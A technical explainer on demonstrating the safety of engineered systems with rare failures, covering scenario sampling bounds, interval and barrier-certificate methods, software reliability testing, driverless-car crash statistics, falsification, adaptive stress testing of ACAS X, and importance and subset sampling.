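The simple formula is safe but gives more samples than needed, especially when there are few design variables. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, use it to illustrate how many samples the method requires. For one variable, an unsafe share of 0.001 and a confidence of 95%, it gives 7,992 samples, while the exact condition needs only 2,995. Their main criticism still holds, because under either formula a tenfold smaller unsafe share takes about ten times as many samples. The number of samples grows much more slowly with confidence. For one design variable and the same unsafe share, reducing the allowed chance of failure from one in 100 to one in 10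 billion takes 23,015 samples instead of 4,603.

More design variables require more samples because they let the optimiser fit the design more closely to the sampled inputs. With n design variables, the best design typically depends on at most n of the N samples, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that the expected unsafe share is at most n/(N + 1). For one variable and 59 samples this is one in 60, the same as the chance that a further run exceeds the largest of 59.

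Choi and colleagues need fewer samples because they make an assumption about the tails of the input distribution. They scale the design variables inside each sampled condition to make the design more cautious. The number of samples can then grow as, for example, 1/√ε instead of 1/ε. The proof requires that ε be sufficiently small and that the limits respond to extreme inputs in a regular way.

### From a small unsafe share to every input

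A scenario design usually fails the requirement to be safe at every input, because it is the cheapest design that is safe at the sampled inputs and has no margin for anything worse. In the wide power-and-flow region, the highest of 4,603 sampled rises is typically about 13.68, so the engineer would build the pipes for that rise. The true worst case is 13.75, at a corner that random samples miss with probability 1. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) shows that the same thing happens whenever the worst inputs have probability zero.

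A Lipschitz constant L can turn a bound on the unsafe share of inputs into a bound on the worst output. If the worst output exceeded the rating by more than L·r, every input within r of the worst one would also produce an output above the rating, and together these inputs have some minimum probability. So if the unsafe share is at most that probability, the worst output exceeds the rating by at most L·r.

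For the pipes, the rise changes by at most 0.125 per unit of power and 1.72 per unit of flow in the wide region. If the worst rise were more than 0.19 above the highest sampled rise, more than 0.1% of the region would exceed that sampled rise. The 4,603 samples rule this out with 99% confidence. Adding 0.19 to the highest sampled rise therefore gives a rating that holds at every input, with 99% confidence. The confidence is still below 100% because the samples may have missed the high rises by chance, but the claim no longer allows a small share of inputs to exceed the rating.

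The number of runs this method needs grows quickly with the number of inputs, as Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out. On the unit cube with d inputs, L = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the points within 0.1 of a corner make up only 0.1ᵈ of the volume. At 99% confidence, the method needs 459 random runs for two inputs and 46 billion for ten, whereas a grid needs 25 and 9.8 million. Random runs leave gaps in some places and overlap in others, so a grid is better for an analyst who knows L and can choose the inputs.

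### Bounds and reachable sets from the equations

An analyst who has the system's equations can calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once. In interval arithmetic, each quantity is a range, and each operation produces a range that contains every possible result. If power is from 90 to 110 and flow is from 8 to 12, dividing power by flow gives a rise between 90/12 = 7.5 and 110/8 = 13.75. This calculation covers every input in the wide region and requires no runs.

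The bounds are exact here because each input appears only once in the formula. When an input appears more than once, the method treats each appearance as if it varied independently. For example, in x(1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, both factors range from 0 to 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the range into ten equal parts lowers the bound to 0.30, and splitting it into 100 lowers it to 0.255. If the limit is 0.28, the analyst needs the finer split to prove safety.

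Interval bounds may be too wide but never too narrow, provided the computer rounds the lower ends down and the upper ends up. If the calculated range lies within the limits, the region is safe. If it doesn't, either the system is unsafe or the bounds are too loose. Splitting the region into smaller boxes can tighten the bounds, but dividing each of ten input ranges into 100 parts produces 10²⁰ boxes.

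In a system that changes over time, the looseness can build up with each step. Suppose each step rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees. The square never grows, but an upright square drawn around it has sides 1.41 times as long. If the analyst replaces the set with such a square after every step, after ten steps the sides are 32 times their true length. Methods for calculating the reachable set get a tighter fit by using ellipsoids or polytopes that rotate with the system. Lew and colleagues note that methods with deterministic guarantees depend on the structure of particular problems, such as linear dynamics, so they apply to fewer systems than sampling does. Some verifiers for neural networks also belong to this group.

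### Barrier certificates

Calculating reachable sets step by step covers only as many steps as the analyst calculates. Suppose that a system's state s changes according to

next s = 0.5s + w,

where w is a disturbance that can take any value between −1 and 1 at each step. The state starts between −1 and 1 and must stay between −2 and 2. After one step it can be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, after two steps between −1.75 and 1.75, and so on. Every step is safe, but the calculation never ends.

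A barrier certificate settles all the steps at once. It is a function h of the state that, in the version Wu and colleagues use, meets three conditions:

1. h is negative at every unsafe state.
2. h is zero or positive at every safe state.
3. From any safe state, and for any disturbance, the next value of h is at least γ times the current one, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If the system starts in a safe state, h then never becomes negative, so the system stays safe. In the example, h = 2 − |s| works. The next state has size at most 0.5|s| + 1, so the next value of h is at least 1 − 0.5|s|, which is half the current value, and the third condition holds with γ = 0.5. Each input here is a starting state and an endless sequence of disturbances, so this calculation covers a region with infinitely many dimensions.

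Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Samari and colleagues warn that failing to find one shows nothing about whether the system is safe. They also describe a more flexible version that allows limited violations of the condition on single steps, as long as it holds over every k steps.

The third condition must hold at every safe state, but an analyst without the equations can check it only at sampled states, which brings back the original problem. For such systems, Wu and colleagues accept a weaker result, that with a stated confidence, the system is very likely to remain safe for one more step from all but a small share of the safe states. They measure this share by volume and argue that it remains valid wherever the system goes. The share does stay the same, but the result would give little protection to a system that spends most of its time in the uncovered states.

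### How hard worst-case analysis is

Having the equations doesn't always make the worst case easy to find. Tempo and Dabbene (1997) turned to sampling in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* because worst-case analysis is difficult when the uncertain parameters affect a system nonlinearly. Alamo and colleagues note that designing a system for every possible input is often NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. (A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give parametric linear matrix inequalities as an example. These are conditions on a matrix that must hold for all values of its uncertain parameters.

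Choi and colleagues note that finding the optimal design is also NP-hard in general when an unsafe share below ε is allowed. The scenario approach avoids this difficulty by accepting a design that probably meets that limit but may not be optimal. The alternative, according to Alamo and colleagues, is to solve a simplified problem whose solutions are all safe, which can lead to an overly cautious design.

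NP-hardness describes the hardest cases of a general problem, and particular cases can be easy, as the power-and-flow example is. It also doesn't prove that the hardest cases take exponential time. No one knows whether fast methods exist for NP-hard problems, which is the open P versus NP question.

None of this affects the count of 5ᵈ runs. An analyst who knows only L and the margin must see that many outputs to rule out a violation, however fast the computer is. A better algorithm could need fewer only by using other facts about the system, such as its equations.

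## Failure-free operation and very small failure probabilities

An analyst who can't justify assumptions like these can only count clean runs, and a very small tolerated failure probability requires an impractical number of them. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below ε takes about 3/ε clean runs, or 3 million if ε is one in a million. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years on a single machine.

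Aircraft designers work to that rate. Under US guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of the same type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains how a failure rate follows from this requirement. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each of ten subsystems has ten ways to fail catastrophically, there are 100 possible failures, and each is allowed a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is only a rough guide, because if all 100 rates were exactly 10⁻⁹, the fleet would suffer one catastrophic failure on average and have a 37% chance of suffering none.

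### Testing software for a billion hours

Software doesn't wear out. A faulty program fails whenever it gets an input that triggers the fault, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs arrive. In 1993 two NASA researchers used this model to work out how much testing life-critical software would need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, write p for the probability of failure per input and K for the number of inputs per hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

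1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ,

which is close to Kpt when Kpt is small. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second gets 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. To keep the failure probability for the flight down to 10⁻⁹, p has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A program that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average. With ten copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. Later writers, including Rushby, often quote this figure, but showing with 95% confidence that the program meets the target would take three times as long, even if no failures occurred.

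Running more copies at once shortens the test proportionally. Testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 34 years with 10,000 copies and about four months with a million. Few kinds of critical equipment exist in such numbers. The copies also have to receive different inputs, because identical programs given identical inputs fail together.

Some engineers hoped to avoid the long test by extrapolating from debugging. A reliability growth model fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix its bugs, then predicts the rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which debugging had reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the probability kept falling at the same pace, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only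 about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also depend on the curve holding far beyond the data.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. Suppose that each version fails on one input in a million and runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two fail together at some point in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, it can be as high as 0.5%. (Butler and Finelli give an upper end of about 1%, but that counts failures of a single version, which the other two would outvote.)

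Independence is doubtful because different programmers can find the same cases hard. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Testing also cannot show that joint failures are rare enough. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the true joint failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, whereas independence would imply about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint rate by a factor of over 300.

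Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use, if engineers can test them much faster than they normally run. At ten inputs a second in real time, testing a single copy takes over a million years on average to produce a failure. For a system that receives one input a day in use but can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, the average is 1.3 years. A reactor's shutdown system fits this exception better than a flight-control program does, because it rarely has to act. Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴, which requires roughly 30,000 failure-free runs. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in every case.

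### What a clean record predicts

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose that an assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another s hours is

t/(t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 99% chance of getting through the 10 million hours of the aircraft fleet's life, the assessor would need 990 million hours without failure. An assessor who wants to claim more from a shorter record has to start with a stronger belief that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with evidence from good engineering practice and from models of the system's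 structure raises the reliability one can demonstrate, but not to the levels that the most critical software needs.

These results hold only if the test inputs follow the distribution the system will meet in use. Suppose a program fails only in its maintenance mode, at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour of use in that mode. Its present users spend 0.1% of their time there, so their overall failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. For a new customer who spends 10% of the time in maintenance mode, the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the present users' failure-free record would make the program look 100 times too reliable. Changing the program causes a similar problem, because the record is for the old version. Deliberately testing unusual inputs can find failures in fewer runs, but an analyst has to correct for the changed distribution before estimating a failure rate from the results.

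### Driverless miles, injuries and deaths

Fatal car crashes are rare, but their rate is still far above the aircraft target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. At 25 miles per hour, that is about one death per 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the aircraft target. A large fleet of cars can accumulate driving hours much faster than a test laboratory can.

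In 2016, collecting enough evidence still looked impossible. In the RAND research institute's report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they match or beat human drivers on safety. The table gives the years this would take 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
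|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

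Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the vehicles. Their time estimates assumed a fleet of 100 vehicles, larger than any they knew of. The mileages in the last row depend on the size of the improvement, since a large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

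| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Chance can't explain the difference in injuries. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of the expected 58. If we treat the human rate as exact, three crashes are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that Waymo's true rate is at most about 13% of the human rate.

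The comparison could still be biased, and Waymo did it itself. Many human crashes go unreported, and Waymo corrects for this only in its figures for injuries of any severity. But missing human crashes would make Waymo's advantage look too small. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by an insurer-funded research institute, reached the conclusion in its title. It is a useful check, though it also relies on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to report to the US road-safety regulator.

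The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on similar streets. They don't support the same claim for snow, which is rare in these cities, or for any particular version of the software, because the data combine many versions. They also don't show that the cars are safe in every situation they may meet, since about 180 of the crashes injured someone.

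Waymo's mileage is enough to show that it matches the US death rate only if none of its crashes was fatal, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, give a US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. By the calculation in the first row of Kalra and Paddock's table, showing a rate that low takes 250 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven more than that, but a single fatal crash would raise the requirement to 395 million miles. The data would put Waymo's rate of fatal crashes below 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of its three or so most serious crashes was fatal, and below 2.9 if all three were.

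The national rate is also the wrong comparison because it covers motorways and country roads and counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, criticise other researchers for mixing these units. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. If its cars were really involved in deaths at a rate 80% below the 2013 human rate, driving about 580 million miles would give Waymo an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers.

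Waymo also offers indirect evidence from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its system took the place of a human driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that fewer people would die with the system driving, but the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. It also covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the system might cause.

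In a January opinion piece for Bloomberg, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) treated the whole question as open. It is still open for deaths, but the evidence on injuries is now strong.

Scanlon and colleagues also warn that, as mileage accumulates, a company could divide its data in many ways, wait until some favourable comparison became significant, and publish only that one. They recommend that companies publish their benchmarks and methods in advance, with an estimate of the mileage each comparison will need.

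### The probability that a system never fails

Regulators can't use the same approach for aircraft software with a required failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so they rely largely on checks of how developers write and verify it. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, finds it puzzling that the DO-178C guidelines set 69 objectives for software associated with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and only 71 for software associated with 10⁻⁹. It is hard to see how two more objectives could make a program 100 times more reliable.

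Littlewood suggested a different way to understand the checks, which Rushby develops. Careful verification makes an assessor more confident that the program has no critical faults. Rushby calls such a program perfect, meaning that it will never fail critically, however long it operates. If every input in the region can occur in use, a perfect program is safe over the whole region. The assessor can then assign a probability to the program being safe over the region, which failure-free runs can't prove.

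Perfection requires more than following the specification, because the specification may be wrong. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because some of its fuel tanks were nearly empty. Both of its fuel-control computers had faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, although that computer could no longer send commands. It kept the backups off because the two main computers had not both failed completely. Rushby classes the software as correct but imperfect.

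Suppose the assessor starts with a probability θ that the system is perfect, and believes that otherwise it fails on each run with probability q. A perfect system always passes n runs, and an imperfect one passes them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection after n clean runs is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).

The table shows the result for θ = 0.9 and 10,000 clean runs.

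| Failure probability q if imperfect | Chance that an imperfect system passes | Probability of perfection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | above 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 36.8% | 0.961 |
| 0.00001 | 90.5% | 0.909 |
| 0.000001 | 99.0% | 0.901 |

The runs are strong evidence against faults that would probably have appeared during them, but almost no evidence against much rarer ones. With q at one in a million, it would take a million clean runs to raise the probability of perfection to 0.961. A single violation reduces that probability to zero. If the programmers then fix the fault, they have a new program that needs its own θ.

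Even a modest probability that software is perfect can give useful assurance over a long lifetime. In the aircraft example, each of the 100 possible failures, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, has a 1% chance of happening at some point in the fleet's 10 million hours. An assessor who is 99% sure that the software can never cause such a failure can give the same assurance for the fleet's life without knowing the hourly rate. The original requirement was also worded in terms of the life of the fleet.

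### Assuming the worst about everything but θ

In practice the assessor doesn't know q. A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability distribution over q's possible values, and few engineers could defend a detailed one. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, whose work Rushby recommends for this step, proposed a conservative approach in which the assessor states only θ and assumes the distribution of q that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

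For a given q, the probability that m more runs will be clean is

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).

A large q does little harm to the prediction because it would have caused a failure in the first n runs, and a very small q does little harm because it will seldom cause one in the next m runs. The worst value lies in between, at about 0.72/n when m = n and θ = 0.9. Spreading the belief over several values of q can't make the prediction any worse, because the result is a weighted average of the predictions for the separate values.

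For m = n, the lowest possible probability of continuing to operate without failure is 2√θ/(1 + √θ). The next table gives this minimum for three lengths of future operation.

| Prior probability of perfection θ | Next n/10 runs | Next n runs | Next 10n runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 0.99 | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

After n runs without failure, an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely gives only about a 50% chance that the next n runs will also be free of failure. If the assessor instead began with a probability of θ = 0.9 that the system cannot fail, that chance is at least 97.4%, whatever the distribution of q, the probability of failure per run if the system can fail.

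The approach also reduces the amount of failure-free operation needed to support a very low failure probability. After n failure-free hours, an assessor with θ = 0.9 can put the chance of failure in the next hour at no more than about 0.039/n, compared with 1/n for an assessor who treats all rates as equally likely. To reach 10⁻⁹, the first assessor needs about 39 million failure-free hours and the second needs a billion. These probabilities are averages over each assessor's beliefs about the failure rate, so they are weaker claims than a 95% bound on the rate.

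Rushby describes how an airline fleet could build up such a record. Flight tests give confidence in the first few months of service, and each failure-free period then gives confidence in the next. The approach works best when each new period is short compared with the record so far. Dividing future service into short periods gives operators a chance to stop if something goes wrong, though it doesn't by itself make the service as a whole any safer.

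### Where the prior comes from

This method's weakness is that θ can determine the conclusion almost by itself. In the last row of the table for 10,000 runs, testing raised the probability of perfection only from 0.9 to 0.901. As the future period grows without limit, the guaranteed chance of no failure falls towards θ, however long the past record. With θ = 0, there is no guarantee for even one more run. An engineer who needs a 99% chance of another n failure-free runs can work backwards to find that θ = 0.961 is just enough, and may be tempted to believe that value because it gives the required result.

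One reply is that every prediction from a failure-free record needs some prior, and this method reduces it to one number that others can see and dispute. Someone who rejects θ = 0.9 can use 0.5 and still get a 97.4% chance of completing the next n/10 runs. This is a good answer for short periods, but for long ones the assessor needs evidence from outside the runs that θ is high.

Rushby suggests interpreting θ empirically as the share of perfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same task with equally careful checks. But measuring that share brings back the problem of counting. By the formula behind the 95/95 rule, showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such programs are perfect would take a sample of 299, all of them perfect, and nobody can be sure that a program is perfect merely because it hasn't failed yet.

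In 2013, Rushby wrote that no plane had crashed because of software, and that there had been enough flying to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ or even 10⁻⁸ per hour. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software, acting on a faulty sensor reading, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Rushby had already traced the software-related incidents before 2013 to flawed requirements, not to mistakes in implementing them. A proof that a program meets its requirements doesn't show that the requirements are right, so it can't justify a high θ unless there is also good reason to trust them.

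A high θ is easiest to defend for a small program with a simple task. Rushby therefore recommends the idea for systems with two channels, a complex main system and a much simpler backup that takes over if the main system fails. If the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. These probabilities can be multiplied, unlike those for the three versions that voted, because a demand that is hard for the main system may also be hard for the backup but doesn't affect whether the backup is perfect.

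The two numbers may be uncertain for the same reason, for example because one team wrote the requirements for both channels, and the assessor then has to allow for that. The bound covers only failures to act when action is needed, but a backup can also intervene when it shouldn't. Rushby gives the example of an American Airlines flight in 1997, on which the cockpit displays of an Airbus A300 restarted while the crew was trying to regain control.

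## Searching for failing inputs instead of drawing them at random

Randomly drawn inputs mostly represent ordinary conditions, so finding a rare violation can take a very large number of runs. An analyst can reduce that number by choosing inputs that are more likely to fail. How to interpret the results depends on whether the aim is to find a counterexample or to estimate the share of inputs that are unsafe.

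A counterexample proves that the system is not safe over the region, however the analyst found it. An estimate of the share of inputs that are unsafe has to correct for how the analyst chose the inputs, because a deliberate search produces violations far more often than ordinary use does. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a counterexample and estimating how often the system fails as separate tasks, and adds a third, finding the most likely failure.

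### Falsification

Engineers call the search for a counterexample falsification. It has three steps:

1. Define a score that measures how far a run stayed from a violation. The score is negative if the run broke a limit.
2. Run the system at a starting input, then use an optimisation method to look for inputs with lower scores.
3. Stop when a score is negative. If the score stops falling while it is still positive, restart from another input.

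In the power-and-flow example, the score can be the limit minus the temperature rise. Suppose the limit is 13.7. In the wide region, only inputs very close to the worst corner violate it, and random sampling would take 13,700 runs on average to find one. An analyst could instead start at the nominal input, try changing the power by 5 or the flow by 1 in each direction, and move to whichever neighbour has the lowest score. Repeating this lowers the flow from 10 to 8 and then raises the power from 100 to 110, where the rise is 13.75, which is above the limit. The search takes 11 runs.

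For a requirement that must hold at every moment, the score has to cover the whole run. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. At each moment, the analyst can take the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and keep the larger number. The score is the lowest of these numbers during the flight. Corso and colleagues mention a weakness of this method, which is that quantities with large values can dominate. If the aircraft are never less than 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the score may stay at 2,500 whether their vertical distance is 50 feet or 2,000, so the optimiser gets no information about vertical distance.

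Optimisers can also get stuck at an input where every small change raises the score, even though a violation exists elsewhere. Restarting from another input helps, as does simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input in order to move on. Both need only the outputs of runs. An analyst who can see inside the system, as with a neural network that classifies images, can also calculate which small change lowers the score fastest.

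### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no violation shows little unless the optimiser comes with a guarantee. Take the narrow power-and-flow region, with its limit of 12, and suppose that a software fault makes the rise jump to 20 when the power is between 95.9 and 96.1 and the flow is between 10.78 and 10.82. Just outside this patch the rise is about 8.9, one of the lowest in the region, so the optimiser moves away from it towards high power and low flow. It stops at the corner, where the rise is 11.67, without finding a violation.

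The patch fills 0.04% of the region, so uniform random sampling would hit it once in 2,500 runs on average. If each score-guided search takes ten runs and only its random starting point has a real chance of landing in the patch, finding the fault takes about 25,000 runs, ten times as many as plain sampling.

If an analyst starts 59 searches from independent random inputs and none finds a violation, the formula behind the 95/95 rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of possible starting points lead the optimiser to a violation. This result is useful when the optimiser can reach each failure from a wide area around it, but in the example the optimiser finds the fault only when it starts inside the patch.

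Some methods fit a statistical model to the runs so far and use it to choose the next ones. Quindlen (2018), in *Data-Driven Methods for Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, uses this approach to predict where in a region a control system meets its requirements. If all the runs fall outside the patch of failing inputs, nothing in the data would lead the model to predict a failure inside it.

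A stronger conclusion needs a Lipschitz constant or the system's equations. Roos, Biannic and Evain, in *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ*, note that genetic algorithms and similar optimisers do well on many aerospace problems but have no formal proof of convergence and give no bound on probability. Their own software repeatedly splits the region into boxes. It uses the equations to prove a box stable or unstable, and otherwise leaves it undecided. For a simple system with two uncertain coefficients, the stable boxes held 92.79% of the probability, the unstable ones 7.20% and the undecided ones 0.01%, after less than a second of computing. (Roos and colleagues describe the coefficients as uniformly distributed, but that would make only 67.5% stable. Their figures fit normal distributions cut at three standard deviations.)

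This search puts every part of the region into one of the three groups, so it can't miss a failing set. But the method needs a linear model of the system, and until shortly before the paper, the software could handle only four or five uncertain quantities in reasonable time. It can now handle about 20.

### Stress-testing a collision avoidance system

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for likely failures of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

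Lee and colleagues wanted likely failures because unlikely ones are too easy to find. In a simulation of road traffic, for example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment. In their aircraft simulations, a learning algorithm controlled how the pilots flew when ACAS X was giving them no instructions. A model based on US radar data supplied the probability of each manoeuvre, and the algorithm received the logarithm of this probability at every step. At the end it received a fixed reward if there was a near-collision, or a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if there wasn't. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the gap between reward and penalty is large enough, the path with the highest total is the most likely path to a near-collision.

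The search started from 100 situations with two aircraft and simulated 2,000 encounters from each. It found near-collisions from 18 of the 100 situations. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond to the first instruction. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 situations. In some of these cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

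Lee and colleagues also compared their method with plain random simulation, giving each the same computing time. The adaptive search was clearly better, but random simulation found no near-collisions at any time limit they tried, so we can't calculate how many times faster the adaptive search was.

The 18% is the search's success rate and does not estimate the risk of flying. In nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for TCAS, the older system it was to replace. The search's simulations also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. They left out the early traffic alerts that make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less likely. For the 82 situations in which the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible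 or the search had missed one.

Engineers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, automated driving and language models, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure. This makes adaptive stress testing less useful for estimating how often a system fails.

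Several of these researchers have written a textbook on the methods, *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues). It first shows how to put validation problems into a common form, then covers falsification, estimating failure probabilities, calculating reachable sets, explaining a system's behaviour and monitoring it in use. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk based on the book, applied some of these methods to two aircraft on a collision course. The speaker set out to find rare failures by optimisation, estimate their probability by sampling, and calculate the reachable set under bounded noise. Only the reachable set calculation can prove the system safe, and only if the noise stays within the bounds.

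### Importance sampling

To estimate a small unsafe share, an analyst can draw inputs from a distribution that produces more violations and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Write p(x) for the probability density of an input in use and q(x) for its density in the test. With N independent runs drawn from q, the estimate is

unsafe share ≈ (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that produce a violation.

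A violation counts for less than one if its input is more likely in the test than in use, and for more than one if its input is less likely. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every violating input.

Suppose a machine's temperature follows the weather. Let z be the outdoor temperature in standard deviations above its mean, and assume z is normally distributed. The machine's output is y = z, and the limit is 5. The unsafe share is the probability that z exceeds 5, about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value would take 349 million runs with z drawn at random.

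An analyst could instead draw z from a normal distribution with the same spread but a mean of 5. About half the runs are then violations, and each has a weight of

p(z)/q(z) = e^(12.5 − 5z),

which is about 3.7 millionths at z = 5 and smaller for hotter weather. Reaching the same 10% standard error takes only 568 runs, about 600,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

The saving depends on choosing q well. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal q produces only violating inputs, in proportion to their probability in use, and gives the exact answer every time. But constructing it requires already knowing the violating set and the unsafe share, so in practice analysts approach it in stages. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws some runs, adjusts q to fit those closest to failure, and repeats. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from a certification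 company, describes a similar sequence of finding the likely failure region, concentrating the tests there, and then certifying the failure probability.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Corso and colleagues describe as multilevel splitting, splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. The unsafe share is the probability that the output passes an easy threshold, multiplied by the probability that it passes a harder one given that it passed the first, and so on up to the limit.

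For the machine, an analyst might start with 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 hottest outputs. These are typically above 1.28. The analyst copies them until there are 1,000 again, then moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the output below 1.28. This gives 1,000 varied inputs from the top 10% of the distribution. Keeping the hottest 100 of these raises the threshold to about 2.33, which only 1% of all outputs exceed. After six rounds the threshold is about 4.75, and about 28.7% of the outputs above it also exceed 5. The estimate is

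0.1⁶ × 0.287 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

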